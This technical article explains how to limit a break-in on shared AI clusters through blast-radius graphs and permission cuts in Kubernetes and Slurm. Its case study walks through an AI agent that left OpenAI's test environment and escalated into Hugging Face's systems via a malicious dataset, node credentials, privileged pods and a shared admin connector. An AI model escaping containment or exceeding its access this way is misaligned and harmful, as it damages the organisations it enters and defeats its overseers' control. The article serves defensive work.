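# Limiting the damage of a break-in on shared AI training and serving clusters

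## What a shared AI platform is made of and why a compromise spreads

A shared AI platform is a cluster of networked machines that an organisation uses to train AI models and run them for users. The machines carry graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Few organisations can afford separate machines for every team, so research groups, product groups, outside customers and automated programs share the same cluster. Each is called a tenant and should not be able to affect the others.

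Limiting the damage of a break-in starts from the assumption that an attacker will get in somewhere, whereas much of computer security aims to keep attackers out. The central quantity is a component's blast radius, which is everything an attacker can read, change or stop after taking over that component. Containment means keeping a compromise within a boundary that defenders set beforehand or draw during the response. How far a compromise can spread depends on how the platform's parts connect, which is quickest to see by following one piece of work through them.

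### A training job

Reflection, a company that publishes the weights of its models, describes such a platform from end to end in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters, and many of the details below come from its training.

A job begins as source code. A build system fetches the code's libraries from a package registry and packages everything into an image, the file a machine uses to start a container. A container is a packaged program that shares the machine's operating-system kernel (the core software that controls the hardware) with other containers on that machine. An image registry stores the image and distributes copies. A well-designed build system also attaches provenance, a signed record of the source and build system that produced the software.

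Next the researcher asks a scheduler for machines. On many platforms the scheduler is part of Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers. Its basic unit of work is the pod, one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together. The request goes to the control plane, the services that accept administrative commands and decide what runs where on a cluster. There, an API server takes the request, a database called etcd holds the state of the cluster, and the scheduler assigns each waiting pod to a node, a single machine that often has eight GPUs. An agent on the node, the kubelet, then makes sure the pod runs.

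The request must pass two checks before it reaches the node. Role-based access control (RBAC) uses rules that attach a list of allowed actions to a role and the role to an identity. Admission control accepts or rejects a workload before the cluster starts it, and might reject one whose image comes from an unknown registry. A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that every pod receives a service account's credentials unless its owner switches that off.

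Slurm, the usual scheduler in supercomputing, has a simpler design. One central manager hands out work, and a small program on each node waits for that work and executes it. SchedMD's *Overview* compares this program to a remote shell. The manager signs a credential that lists the nodes on which a job step may run. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, users can issue Slurm's commands from anywhere in the cluster, so a compromised job already runs where its owner could submit more jobs. Some sites run both Slurm and Kubernetes. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer where Slurm schedules the largest jobs and Kubernetes handles sensitive data and model hosting on nodes reserved from Slurm.

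Once the job has its nodes, a distributed training framework splits the model and data across the GPUs and coordinates how they exchange partial results at every step. Reflection built its own framework. Many others use Ray, a general framework for distributed programs that relies heavily on the surrounding network to block unauthorized users. Beam's pretraining, the long first phase of training, used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days.

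Ordinary networking would slow this traffic down too much. Inside a rack, each of Reflection's GPUs communicates over a dedicated link at 1.8 terabytes per second. Between racks, the GPUs use remote direct memory access, in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the operating system. This faster networking weakens security. Watson and colleagues found that on Isambard-AI's interconnect, such traffic bypasses the place where Kubernetes applies its network rules, and that without modification all containers on a node share the same network devices. The team had to adopt patched drivers to keep tenants apart.

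The job reads its data from shared storage and writes checkpoints back to it. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the model and training state that lets the job resume after a failure. Beam's pretraining job saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps and recovered from interruptions 103 times, about once every five hours. Anyone who can read that storage can copy the model, and anyone who can write to it can alter the model within hours, because restarting the trainer loads the previous checkpoint.

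Other systems support the job. On Reflection's platform, a health agent runs on every GPU node, a repair system reboots or power-cycles machines that fail health checks, and monitoring software sends execution traces to an outside company. Those traces are an example of egress, which is network traffic that leaves a workload, a cluster or an organisation.

### An inference request

A user's prompt passes through many of the same parts. It typically arrives at a gateway that checks the user's key, and a router forwards it to a serving instance, a group of GPUs that together hold one copy of the model. On Isambard-AI, the instance uses vLLM, a program that runs language models efficiently, on top of Ray, which spreads the model over several nodes. Ray's pods are started and stopped by KubeRay, a Kubernetes operator, which is a program that manages an application on the cluster. While the model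 generates its answer, GPU memory holds intermediate results computed from the prompt, so this memory is as sensitive as the conversation.

The serving fleet gets its images from a registry and its weights from storage, and a control plane starts its pods. If training uses the same three services, a compromise of any one of them affects both training and serving.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, ties training and serving even more closely together. During Beam's reinforcement learning, the serving instances pulled new weights directly from the trainer's memory and relayed them to one another, and each instance verified the weights it received before using them. Inference nodes made up about 80% of that job's resources. Putting training in one zone and serving in another would split such a job between the two zones.

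### Why permissions are broad

Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* warns that, by default, all pods in a cluster can communicate with each other and their traffic is unencrypted. The default service account, however, can do almost nothing on the API server beyond discovering what the API offers. Most excess permissions on AI clusters come from what administrators add later.

They add some of it because the hardware requires it. NVIDIA distributes an operator that installs GPU drivers on a cluster. According to NVIDIA's *Security Considerations*, the driver containers and the toolkit that gives other containers access to GPUs must run in privileged mode and see the host's own processes, because they load kernel modules, restart system services and reach the host's files and devices. Each GPU node the operator manages therefore hosts a program with nearly full control of the machine. The same page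 lists seven known vulnerabilities in the toolkit or the operator, all with fixes. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* also list as a known issue that pods requesting GPUs cannot use user namespaces, a feature that makes the administrator account inside a container an ordinary account outside it.

These rights are also standing privileges, which are permissions that an identity holds even when it isn't using them. For example, a driver container loads a kernel module when it starts or upgrades, but its pod remains privileged in between.

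Distributed training requires other rights. A training job on a hundred nodes needs processes on all of them and open connections among them, and the software that manages such jobs has to watch and create pods wherever they run. Wolf (2026), in *Why RBAC Isn't Enough*, writes that operators for distributed training usually install with roles valid for the whole cluster, so installing one for a single team also gives its controller access to other teams' areas. He adds that when the platform team is slow to grant access, researchers ask for service accounts with overly broad permissions or work around the platform altogether. The article gives no counts and appears on the website of ClearML, which sells a product for isolating tenants. The claim about operators is easy to check in any given operator's configuration. The claim about researchers is plausible, and an organisation can test it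 by comparing the rights its service accounts hold with the rights they use.

Broad rights matter most once an attacker controls a node. Containers on a node share a kernel, so a flaw in that kernel or in the container software can let an attacker escape from a container to the machine. Reserving nodes for one tenant helps somewhat, but the Kubernetes documentation warns that a skilled attacker could use the permissions of the kubelet, or of other pods on that node, to reach workloads elsewhere in the cluster. Each privileged helper on a node may give the attacker another credential for this lateral movement, the spread from one compromised component to others. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* concludes that within Kubernetes only the cluster provides a strong security boundary.

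A compromise spreads partly for historical reasons. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency, traces much of the architecture of AI data centres to supercomputers, which were developed for large, tightly coupled jobs. Many tenants now share systems built on designs that made sense for one large job at a time.

### Why changes arrive so fast

An attacker who tampers with an update can reach every machine that installs it. The usual precaution is a staged rollout, which installs the update on a few machines first and on the rest after a waiting period. Operators of AI platforms are under pressure to shorten or skip the wait.

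Beam's pretraining shows why there is pressure to deploy fixes quickly. Reflection treated the launch as a software release. It created a code branch that was meant to stay unchanged during the run, built one image for all jobs and tested the final configuration at reduced scale. Then credentials for the job's own identity expired mid-run and crashed it. The fix was not in the release, so engineers added it during the run. For the last fifth of the training steps, they relaunched the job with a bundle of fixes, and the share of time that went into lasting progress rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. On 6,144 GPUs, that difference equals the work of roughly 1,170 GPUs. A security team that asks to delay such a bundle by a week should expect objections, because the run would lose that much work for the whole week.

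That flagship run had a named owner and a frozen branch, but everyday experiments usually have neither. A researcher edits a script, adds a library and launches the job, often several times in an afternoon, and nobody else reads the code before it runs with the researcher's permissions. Images also change. Reflection's task images, which hold the exercises for reinforcement learning, put frequently changing source code on top of stable base layers, and outside vendors receive the same base layers to build on.

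At Reflection, a dependency update has to reproduce known outputs before engineers can merge it, and new GPU kernels have to leave the training loss unchanged. These tests catch numerical errors, but a malicious update that computes the right numbers and also copies a credential would pass them.

A bad library does more damage when it is widely deployed, and fast releases leave less time to catch it. In one experiment, it is a small problem if that experiment can reach only its own files. If the library is part of a node agent, it runs with the agent's privileges on every GPU machine, and a fast release process may deliver it to all of them before anyone notices a fault on the first.

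### Where a compromise can start

An outsider has no account and must get in through something that faces the internet, such as the serving gateway or a forgotten dashboard, or with a stolen credential. Another tenant already has an account and legitimately runs code on the cluster. Google Cloud tells operators to isolate tenants from one another to limit the harm from compromised tenants as well as malicious ones. An insider, such as an administrator or a researcher, may not need to break through any boundary, because the permissions they need for their job are already enough to do the damage.

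Two other starting points are poisoned dependencies and malicious data files, both of which the platform fetches itself. A poisoned dependency is a library into which someone has inserted hostile code. It enters through the package registry and runs first in the build system or in the job that installs it. A malicious data file does harm when a program opens it, because some data formats and loading tools can execute code. The intrusion described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) began with such a dataset. Data-processing nodes routinely open files from strangers, so they deserve more suspicion than their size suggests.

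The newest starting point is an AI agent, a model that writes and runs commands to complete a task. A platform that hosts agents runs unreviewed code by design. Beam's reinforcement learning generated over 100 million task attempts in about four weeks, and the attempts that used tools ran in sandboxes, disposable environments spread over more than 20 clusters. Reflection filters each sandbox's network access because an agent's behaviour or the volume of its requests can harm outside systems, and because an agent with open access may cheat on its task. Both problems can arise without an attacker. An agent may cross a boundary because doing so helps with its task, and a person may also steer it there with instructions hidden in a web page or a file.

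These cases differ in how likely they are and who can prevent them. The differences matter less when calculating the blast radius. That calculation starts from the compromised component and the credentials it can reach. For example, a hostile library and a misbehaving agent running in the same pod under the same service account can reach the same things.

### An example platform

Concrete numbers make that calculation easier to follow. The later worked examples use an invented platform of 200 nodes with eight GPUs each.

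| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Training | 150 nodes, 1,200 GPUs |
| Serving | 40 nodes, 320 GPUs |
| Data processing | 10 nodes, 80 GPUs |
| Second cluster | separate machines, same management tool |
| People | 60 researchers |
| Changes per day | 300 job launches, 10 serving releases |

Three hundred launches a day is about one every five minutes, or five a day for each researcher. If a colleague spent ten minutes reviewing each launch, the reviews would take 50 working hours a day. Most jobs will therefore start without a human having read their code, so the platform has to automatically limit what they can reach.

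The second cluster has its own control plane and machines, but the management tool needs administrative credentials for both clusters. An attacker who takes over that tool can use those credentials to reach both clusters without breaking through the boundary between them.

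## Working out what one compromised component can reach

A defender can work out a component's blast radius before any attack by drawing the platform as a graph of points joined by arrows, then following the arrows outward from that component. Each point is an identity or a resource. An arrow, or edge, from x to y means that an attacker who controls x can also take control of y.

### Drawing the graph

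The work begins with an inventory of identities and resources. The identities include staff accounts, service accounts, the roles that a cloud provider attaches to machines, and the keys that programs use to log in to one another. The resources include pods, nodes, storage, databases, image registries and the control plane of every cluster. Each Kubernetes secret, an object that stores passwords or keys, needs its own entry because it may give access to many other resources.

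Any one of three kinds of access justifies an edge. The attacker may be able to act as another identity, for example by asking the control plane for a new token in that identity's name. The attacker may be able to read another identity's credentials, which can be stored in a secret, in a file on the node or in environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts). Or the attacker may be able to start a workload on another machine, usually through permission to create pods there.

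Once the edges are in place, a simple search finds the blast radius of x. Start with a set that contains only x. Add every component that an edge leads to from inside the set, and repeat until a pass adds nothing new. The final set, R(x), is the blast radius. To compare different components, give each component y a value v(y) and add up the values in the set:

V(x) = Σ v(y), for every y in R(x)

The value assigned to each type of node is a matter of judgement. An organisation might count a data-processing node as one point, a training node as two and a serving node, which handles customers' conversations, as five.

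Some steps require the attacker to have two things at once. If a database accepts connections from only a few addresses, it joins the reachable set only when the attacker has both its password and a machine at one of those addresses. An edge to the database from the password alone would overstate the attacker's reach. How far the attacker can go also depends on the kind of access they have. An attacker who can read a store of search logs has reached that store, but can go no further from there unless the logs contain credentials.

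A defender can also follow the same graph's arrows backwards from the model weights to find every component whose compromise would expose the weights, then use the results to decide where to spend money.

It helps to write the result as plain statements of what an attacker can and cannot do, because a tester can then try to disprove each one. *C8s* (2026), which proposes a Kubernetes design that keeps workloads encrypted even in memory, does this for a compromised control plane. According to the paper, the attacker could refuse to schedule workloads, terminate pods and disrupt the service programs use to find each other, but could not read workload data, start unauthorised workloads or obtain the keys that decrypt models.

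### Why a list of permissions understates the reach

Most access audits list accounts and the actions each may take. Such a list covers only one step. For example, it shows that a worker can read a particular secret, but not what the secret contains or what those contents give access to. Datadog Security Labs released KubeHound, an open-source tool that maps attack paths through a Kubernetes cluster, to move defenders from lists to graphs.

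Entries on the list can also grant more access than they appear to, even one as routine as the right to create pods. *Making Secure Software Insecure without Changing Its Code* (2022) describes how an account with that right in a single namespace, a named partition of a cluster, can become administrator of the entire cluster. The account starts a pod that has access to the node's files, which include administrative credentials.

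RBAC alone cannot prevent this. *KubeFence* (2025) points out that RBAC allows or forbids a whole type of object and cannot filter the fields inside it. An account that can create an ordinary pod can therefore also create one with full control of the machine it runs on, unless admission control or a similar filter rejects the request. An auditor who sees "create pods" in a list of permissions needs to know which filters are in force before deciding how many edges to draw.

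hack.lu's *KubeHound*, the abstract of a conference talk about the tool, claims that understanding these dependencies is beyond human capability. That seems fair for a cluster with thousands of service accounts. But a first map of the twenty most privileged components fits on a whiteboard, and it will often turn up the worst paths.

### One worker on the example platform

Suppose an attacker takes over one worker pod on the example platform's ten data-processing nodes. An audit has found these edges:

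| Attacker controls | Can also control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The worker | Its node | The pod runs in privileged mode |
| The worker | The management tool's credential | The worker's service account can read a secret that several services share |
| The worker's node | The storage agent's account | The agent runs on every node and keeps its token there |
| The storage agent's account | All 200 nodes | The account may create pods anywhere, and admission control accepts privileged pods |
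| All 200 nodes | The management tool's credential | Part of the tool runs on a serving node |
| The management tool's credential | The main cluster | The credential has administrator rights there |
| The management tool's credential | The second cluster | The same credential has administrator rights there too |

An attacker who compromises one data-processing worker can reach the whole platform, even though the worker's direct permissions cover only one node and one secret. The first pass of the search adds that node and the management credential. The second adds the storage agent's account and, through the management credential, both clusters. A third pass adds nothing, because an administrator of the main cluster already controls its nodes.

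The next step is to remove edges and run the search again. In the table below, a cluster counts as lost if the attacker controls all its nodes or has administrator rights on it. The node count covers only the main cluster.

| Change | Nodes lost | Clusters lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2 |
| Run the worker without privileged mode | 200 | 2 |
| Keep the storage agent off data-processing nodes | 200 | 2 |
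| Remove the storage agent's right to create pods | 200 | 2 |
| Take the management credential out of the shared secret | 200 | 2 |
| Move the management tool off the serving node | 200 | 2 |
| Remove the management credential's rights on the main cluster | 200 | 2 |
| Give the second cluster its own credential, kept outside the main cluster | 200 | 1 |
| Credential out of the shared secret, and worker without privileged mode | 0 | 0 |
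| Credential out of the shared secret, and no storage agent on data-processing nodes | 1 | 0 |
| Credential out of the shared secret, and no right to create pods for the storage agent | 1 | 0 |

Six of the seven changes don't reduce the total when made alone. The worker has one route through its node and another through the shared secret, and closing one leaves the other open. Only a separate credential for the second cluster reduces the total by itself. It has to be kept outside the main cluster, because an attacker who controls all 200 nodes could otherwise read it.

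Protecting the main cluster requires two changes, one for each route. Removing the management credential's rights on the main cluster can be one of them, but the attacker can then still take over the second cluster. Protecting both clusters with only two changes requires removing the management credential from the shared secret. The better second change is to remove the storage agent's right to create pods, which limits the loss to one node whether or not the container boundary holds. Running the worker without privileged mode instead would leave the attacker with no nodes if the boundary held. But an attacker who escaped through a kernel flaw could use the storage agent's account to reach all 200 nodes, and from there the management credential and the second cluster. Dropping privileged mode is still worth doing as a third change.

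Sometimes a defender can narrow an edge but not remove it. For example, the storage agent may need to start helper pods on the ten data-processing nodes. If admission control confines it to those nodes, and the management credential is no longer in the shared secret, an attacker who compromises the agent can reach 10 of 200 nodes, or 5%. With the values suggested earlier, they account for 10 of 510 points, or about 2%.

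### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A real intrusion followed a similar route in July 2026, when an AI agent that had left OpenAI's test environment broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI published a technical report in August.

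The intruder started with a worker that processes datasets uploaded by users. It found Hugging Face users' login tokens in public places and used them to upload malicious datasets. Flaws in the handling of a dataset's configuration let it read files from a worker and later run code there. Reading files was already serious because the worker's environment variables contained cloud keys and a database password with no expiry date. *Every credential was a read* (2026), a close reading of the timeline by the identity security company Delinea, draws the useful rule that a flaw that lets an attacker read any file exposes at least every credential the workload holds.

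From the worker, the intruder could contact the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a machine the credentials for its role. With those credentials, the intruder could interact with the cluster as the node. It then obtained 24-hour tokens for the service accounts of the storage driver, which connects pods to storage. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission rule rejected privileged ones. The intruder started a privileged pod and took over the node it ran on. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the intruder went on to eleven nodes. OpenAI's report confirms full control of at least one.

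Trinh and Nguyen had described this route three years earlier in *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (2023), so a map of known edges could have included it.

The intruder used its control of a node and the tokens it had collected to read the cluster's secrets. One secret contained 136 keys, including a key to the company's virtual private network (VPN) and the credential of an internal connector to Hugging Face's clusters. The architecture diagram showed these clusters as separate, but Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for all of them and placed it in `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. Everywan notes that no vulnerability was involved here.

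The VPN key gave the intruder access to the company's internal network. Another credential gave it write access to source code, and OpenAI reports that the intruder downloaded four private code repositories.

The table pairs the excessive grant at each step with a control that removes it. Most of the controls come from Hatagale's checklist or Hugging Face's own repairs.

| Step | Grant that was too broad | Control that removes it |
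|---|---|---|
| Dataset to worker | The dataset loader could read the worker's own files, including its stored keys | Restrict the loader to the dataset, and replace stored keys with short-lived credentials |
| Worker to node identity | Pods could reach the metadata service | Block that access for all pods |
| Node identity to node control | The storage driver could create pods throughout the cluster, including privileged ones | Remove the right, and reject privileged pods at admission |
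| Node to company-wide keys | One secret held 136 keys | Give each service its own secret |
| Keys to other clusters | One connector credential had administrator rights on many clusters | Issue a separate credential with limited rights for each cluster |
| Keys to internal network | A VPN key meant for automated builds could enrol new devices again and again | Accept the key only from known machines, and narrow what it reaches |
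| Network to source code | An app's credential could change repositories | Allow writing only where the app needs it |

The intruder took longest to cross the boundary between the worker and its node. Delinea reports that the intruder read the worker's service-account token at 10:10 UTC on 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 19:53 for the privileged pod and 22:43 for administrator access to several clusters. By those times, getting from the worker to the node took almost ten hours, and reaching the clusters took less than three more. OpenAI puts the first command on a worker at 16:07, which would cut the first step to under four hours, still longer than the second.

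### How many clusters the intruder controlled

Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts differ on how much access the intruder gained. According to the timeline, as Delinea relates it, the intruder had administrator rights on two clusters within one second and reached most of the clusters where the connector had the same rights. AuthMind adds that the connector had those rights on nearly every cluster behind it. OpenAI's report lists "administrator-equivalent access" to one cluster and a privileged pod in another, and elsewhere describes administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters. It also says the connector advertised about 54 destinations.

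The figures may differ partly because the companies counted different things. Hugging Face's figures seem to include every cluster where the stolen credential had administrator rights, while OpenAI's lower figure seems to cover what its agents demonstrably did. The broader count is the right one for a blast radius, because the intruder could have reached any cluster that would have accepted the credential, including those it never touched.

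The accounts also differ on how the intruder got the connector's credential. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the intruder read the secrets using its control of a node and tokens obtained along the way. According to OpenAI's report, it read the credential using a compromised worker's service-account token. If OpenAI is right, there was a shorter route, much like the one through the shared secret on the example platform, and rejecting privileged pods would not have blocked it. Hatagale warns more generally that admission control does not catch an unprivileged container whose service account can read the cluster's secrets. In either case, a separate credential for each cluster would have limited the damage, provided that the 136-key secret did not contain all of those credentials.

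### What held, and what the intruder got

Several controls did hold. Delinea lists these:

- The node role's cloud permissions blocked every attempt to change cloud resources. The intruder sent the destructive requests as dry runs, which test a permission without carrying out the action.
- The credential store and the cluster's key system refused 84 operations.
- The main production database accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses, and the intruder never reached it.
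- Execution policies in the build system blocked an attempt to compromise it.
- A list of permitted web addresses stopped the dataset loader from contacting the metadata service.

All five worked without anyone having to notice the attack, but some were stronger than others. The address list covered only network requests, so the intruder got around it by having the worker read local files. OpenAI reports that in the build system, the intruder changed a private repository, opened a draft change request and triggered an automated workflow that contacted an outside address. Nobody merged the change, and nothing from it reached production.

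Fortune (2026) reports that most of the intruder's actions led nowhere. Delinea counts only 271 actions, about 1.5% of the total, in the phases that spread through Hugging Face's internal systems. The intruder was in effect searching the graph by trial and error. Organisations tolerate paths that look too long to be practical, partly because a human attacker might give up after a hundred dead ends. That reasoning is much weaker against software that can try thousands of steps over a weekend. Hugging Face similarly concluded that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

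Monitoring tools produced signals during the intrusion, and Hugging Face's AI-based security system combined them into a picture of an attack. But the system failed to raise the severity of the alert, so it did not page the on-call team. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying that it lost "precious time in the response" as a result. According to noze, the signals were never combined, but the quotation supports Delinea's version. The team eventually identified the entry point and cut off access on 13 July.

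The known damage was limited. Hugging Face says the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that appear to contain challenges and solutions for cybersecurity tests. The intruder also read an internal database used for serving datasets, including operational records of search queries, but the logs contain no sign of changes or bulk copying. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints. But the intruder took source code and many credentials, including a key for signing identity tokens.

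The repairs went beyond the known damage. Hugging Face closed the flaws in dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes, tightened admission control and changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. It also blocked pods from the metadata service, shut down the connector to rebuild it, and wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. It replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the intruder had never accessed. Delinea says so many had to be replaced because they were long-lived, shared and stored together, which made it impossible to prove what the intruder had not reached. Delinea sells products that address this problem, but its argument is sound. An organisation with good logs and an accurate map of what each component could reach could have justified replacing fewer credentials.

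### What the map leaves out

A map built from permissions has no edge for a vulnerability that nobody has found. Before July, an auditor at Hugging Face would have had no reason to draw an edge from a user with an upload token to the inside of a worker. Defenders usually deal with this by assuming that any component that handles outside input will be compromised, and starting the search there. They can also add hypothetical edges, such as an escape from every container to its node, and check whether the total rises sharply. On the example platform, this test separated two pairs of changes with almost the same score. An unknown flaw in the middle of the graph is harder to allow for, especially in a service shared by many otherwise separate parts of the platform.

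Inventories also go out of date. The example platform starts 300 jobs a day, so a map drawn every night can be nearly 300 launches old before it is redrawn. If jobs run from a few approved templates with fixed service accounts, it makes more sense to redraw the map whenever someone changes a role, a secret or an admission rule than to redraw it for every job. Reviewing these changes one at a time is not enough. According to OpenAI's report, gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A reviewer who sees only one of them may have no reason to object.

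The largest omission is often access granted by systems outside the cluster. At Hugging Face, the VPN key carried a label for automated builds, and AuthMind reports that the network's rules for that label exposed 22 machines, including connectors to source control. Those rules belong to the VPN, so an inventory taken from Kubernetes alone would miss them. It would also miss cloud roles, build systems and apps authorised to change the organisation's code. Datadog sells a graph that extends to cloud identities and storage, and a defender can add the remaining systems by hand. Leaked credentials are harder to include. OpenAI reports that the intruder found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, and no inventory of Hugging Face's own systems would have listed that dataset as a place where its users' credentials were stored.

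## Cutting down permissions for people and programs

Many edges on a blast-radius map come from permissions that an administrator granted and can revoke. To revoke them without stopping people's work, the administrator needs to know how the cluster checks a request. The same permission can be harmless in one place and give full control in another.

### How Kubernetes checks a request

A Kubernetes permission has two parts. A role lists actions, such as get, list, create and delete, and the types of object they apply to. A binding gives the role to a person, group or service account. A role binding applies in one namespace, while a cluster role binding applies in all of them, including any created later. The same role can therefore grant control of one team's pods or every team's, depending on the binding.

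When a request arrives, the API server identifies the sender and authorizes the action if any binding allows it. RBAC has no rules that forbid anything, so adding a narrow binding doesn't restrict what a broad one allows. The administrator has to find the broad binding and delete it. If an authorized request would create or change something, admission control then inspects its contents.

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends limiting permissions to a namespace wherever possible and warns against wildcards, which grant access to every type of object, including types added later. If an administrator grants a wildcard and later installs a training operator, the holder automatically gets control of the operator's jobs.

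### How Slurm checks a job

Slurm uses accounts and partitions to control who can run jobs and where. An account is a group of users whose computing time Slurm records and can limit. A partition is a named set of nodes with its own queue, and its settings can list which accounts or Unix groups may submit jobs to it. The site has to turn on account enforcement, or Slurm will accept jobs from users who belong to no account. Each job runs as the Unix user who submitted it, so ordinary file permissions determine what it can read. Users can cancel their own jobs but need a special role to cancel anyone else's.

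Slurm also has to verify who is submitting each job. Many sites use MUNGE, a small service on every node that authenticates users with a secret key shared by all the nodes. An attacker with administrator control of one node can read that key and pose as any user, including Slurm's own administrator. Accounts and partitions help against an attacker with an ordinary login, but they offer little protection against one who has administrator control of a node. Operators should therefore treat administrator rights on any compute node in a Slurm cluster as administrator rights on the whole cluster.

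Slurm can also control access to the fast network. Watson and colleagues explain that on Isambard-AI's interconnect, a privileged service such as Slurm's plugin sets which users on each node may open direct memory connections and which isolated domain they may use. Someone who controls the node could presumably change those settings.

### Permissions that amount to administrator rights

Some Kubernetes permissions look modest but let the holder gain many others. Most of the entries below come from Kubernetes, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* highlights four of the same permissions: `escalate`, `bind`, creating persistent volumes and creating certificate requests.

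| Permission | What the holder can do with it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Create pods, or objects that create pods | Use any service account or secret in the namespace | Keep powerful accounts and secrets in other namespaces |
| Get, list or watch secrets | Read their contents, with any of the three actions | Allow "get" on named secrets only |
| Impersonate | Act with another user's rights | Name the identities it covers |
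| Escalate or bind | Hand out rights the holder lacks | Cluster administrators only |
| Create service-account tokens | Log in as an existing, more powerful account | Name the accounts it covers |
| Get on `nodes/proxy` | Run commands in every pod on a node | Give monitoring tools `nodes/metrics` instead |
| Create persistent volumes | Reach the node's own disk | Let users request storage through claims |
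| Create and approve client certificates | Issue a login in any name | Cluster administrators only |
| Change admission webhooks | Read, and sometimes alter, every object the cluster admits | A separate identity used only for that |
| Patch a namespace | Relabel it so that weaker rules apply | Cluster administrators only |

An auditor who treats "get" as read-only will miss the `nodes/proxy` entry. Commands run through that permission also bypass admission control and don't appear in the audit log.

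The damage each entry allows depends on the scope of its binding. An identity that can create pods in one namespace effectively has every permission of every service account there, so Kubernetes advises treating boundaries inside a namespace as weak. With a cluster-wide binding, the same right covers the whole cluster, as the storage driver's did at Hugging Face.

The Kubernetes documentation suggests that administrators work from a low-privileged account and impersonate a stronger one only when they need it, to prevent accidents. This doesn't protect against an attacker who steals the low-privileged account, because the attacker can also impersonate the stronger one.

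Narrow permissions can stop an attacker who has stolen credentials. OpenAI reports that during the July 2026 intrusion, one agent obtained the temporary credentials of a Hugging Face node. Those credentials let it read information about that node and its pod, but the cluster refused its attempts to list more objects or read secrets. A different agent got further only because the storage driver's account had much broader permissions.

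### Cutting down what programs can do

The first step is to give each workload its own service account. When a data loader and an evaluation job share one, each has the rights of both, and responders can't tell from the logs which of them acted. Revoking a shared credential also breaks every program that uses it, so they hesitate to do it. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents used a login for an internal package service that many research workloads shared by design. They combined it with a flaw in the service to become its administrator. OpenAI removed the login from new research workloads in early July.

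The next step is to stop giving pods API tokens they don't need. A training script that reads data and writes checkpoints doesn't need to call the API server. An administrator can switch the token off for a service account by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false, but whoever writes a pod can switch it back on, because the same setting on the pod takes precedence. An admission rule therefore has to enforce the default. Some frameworks do call the API server, for example to add workers during a run, and they will fail until someone gives them their own service account.

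Operators are the third place to cut permissions, because many of them install with rights over the whole cluster. If an operator manages jobs in one namespace, a role binding in that namespace is usually enough. Operators that install drivers or storage on every node can't be limited to one namespace, and Kubernetes guidance is to run few such powerful pods and keep them away from untrusted ones.

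The fourth reduction is an admission rule that blocks privileged pods. Kubernetes has a built-in check with three levels, which administrators set by labelling a namespace. "Privileged" allows everything. "Baseline" blocks the best-known routes from a pod to its node, including privileged mode and access to the node's files. "Restricted" also requires programs to run as ordinary users and give up most special rights. Researchers' namespaces should have at least Baseline.

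Legitimate training jobs can fail the Baseline check because software for remote direct memory access often requests the right to lock memory in place, which Baseline doesn't permit. Administrators under pressure may then exempt the whole namespace, which also lets in privileged pods. A custom rule that adds only that right keeps the rest of the protection. GPU driver containers do need privileged mode, so they belong in a namespace where researchers can't create pods.

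Finally, training, serving and data processing should have separate identities. On the example platform, the division could look like this:

| Identity | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Uploaded files | Cleaned datasets, in a holding area |
| Training | Approved datasets and its own checkpoints | New checkpoints |
| Release | Checkpoints chosen for release | Released weights |
| Serving | Released weights | Its own logs |

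An attacker who takes over a serving pod can then copy the released weights but can't alter them or reach unreleased ones. The release identity can do more harm than the others because it controls which model customers get. It should exist only in a short job that starts after a second person approves the job. Reinforcement learning doesn't fully fit the table because its inference pods take weights straight from the trainer. Those pods should use an identity that belongs to the training job, so that customer-facing pods never need access to a trainer.

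### A training operator before and after

Suppose the example platform installs an operator that starts distributed training jobs. The roles below are invented but typical of such software.

| Object | Before: every namespace | After: the training namespace |
|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | All actions | Read, and update status |
| Pods | All actions | Read, create, delete |
| Services that let workers find each other | All actions | Read, create, delete |
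| Secrets | Read, create | None |
| Service accounts, roles and bindings | Create, bind | None |
| Nodes | Read | None |

The old role let the operator manage secrets so that it could generate keys for each job's workers. Now an administrator creates the keys beforehand, and the job template names them. The kubelet delivers them to the pod, so the operator never has to read them. The old role also let the operator create a service account for every job. Jobs now share a single account, `trainer`, with fixed rights. Installing the operator still adds a new type of object to the whole cluster, but an administrator can do that with rights that the running operator never holds.

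The new role is still dangerous by itself, because it can create pods. Three additions limit it:

- Admission rules require pods in the training namespace to run as `trainer`, without privileged mode, on the 150 training nodes only, and to mount only approved secrets.
- The operator runs in a namespace of its own, so that nobody who can start a training pod can use the operator's account.
- The rules check every pod, including those the operator creates for a researcher. Otherwise, anyone allowed to submit a training job could have the operator start a pod that they may not start themselves.

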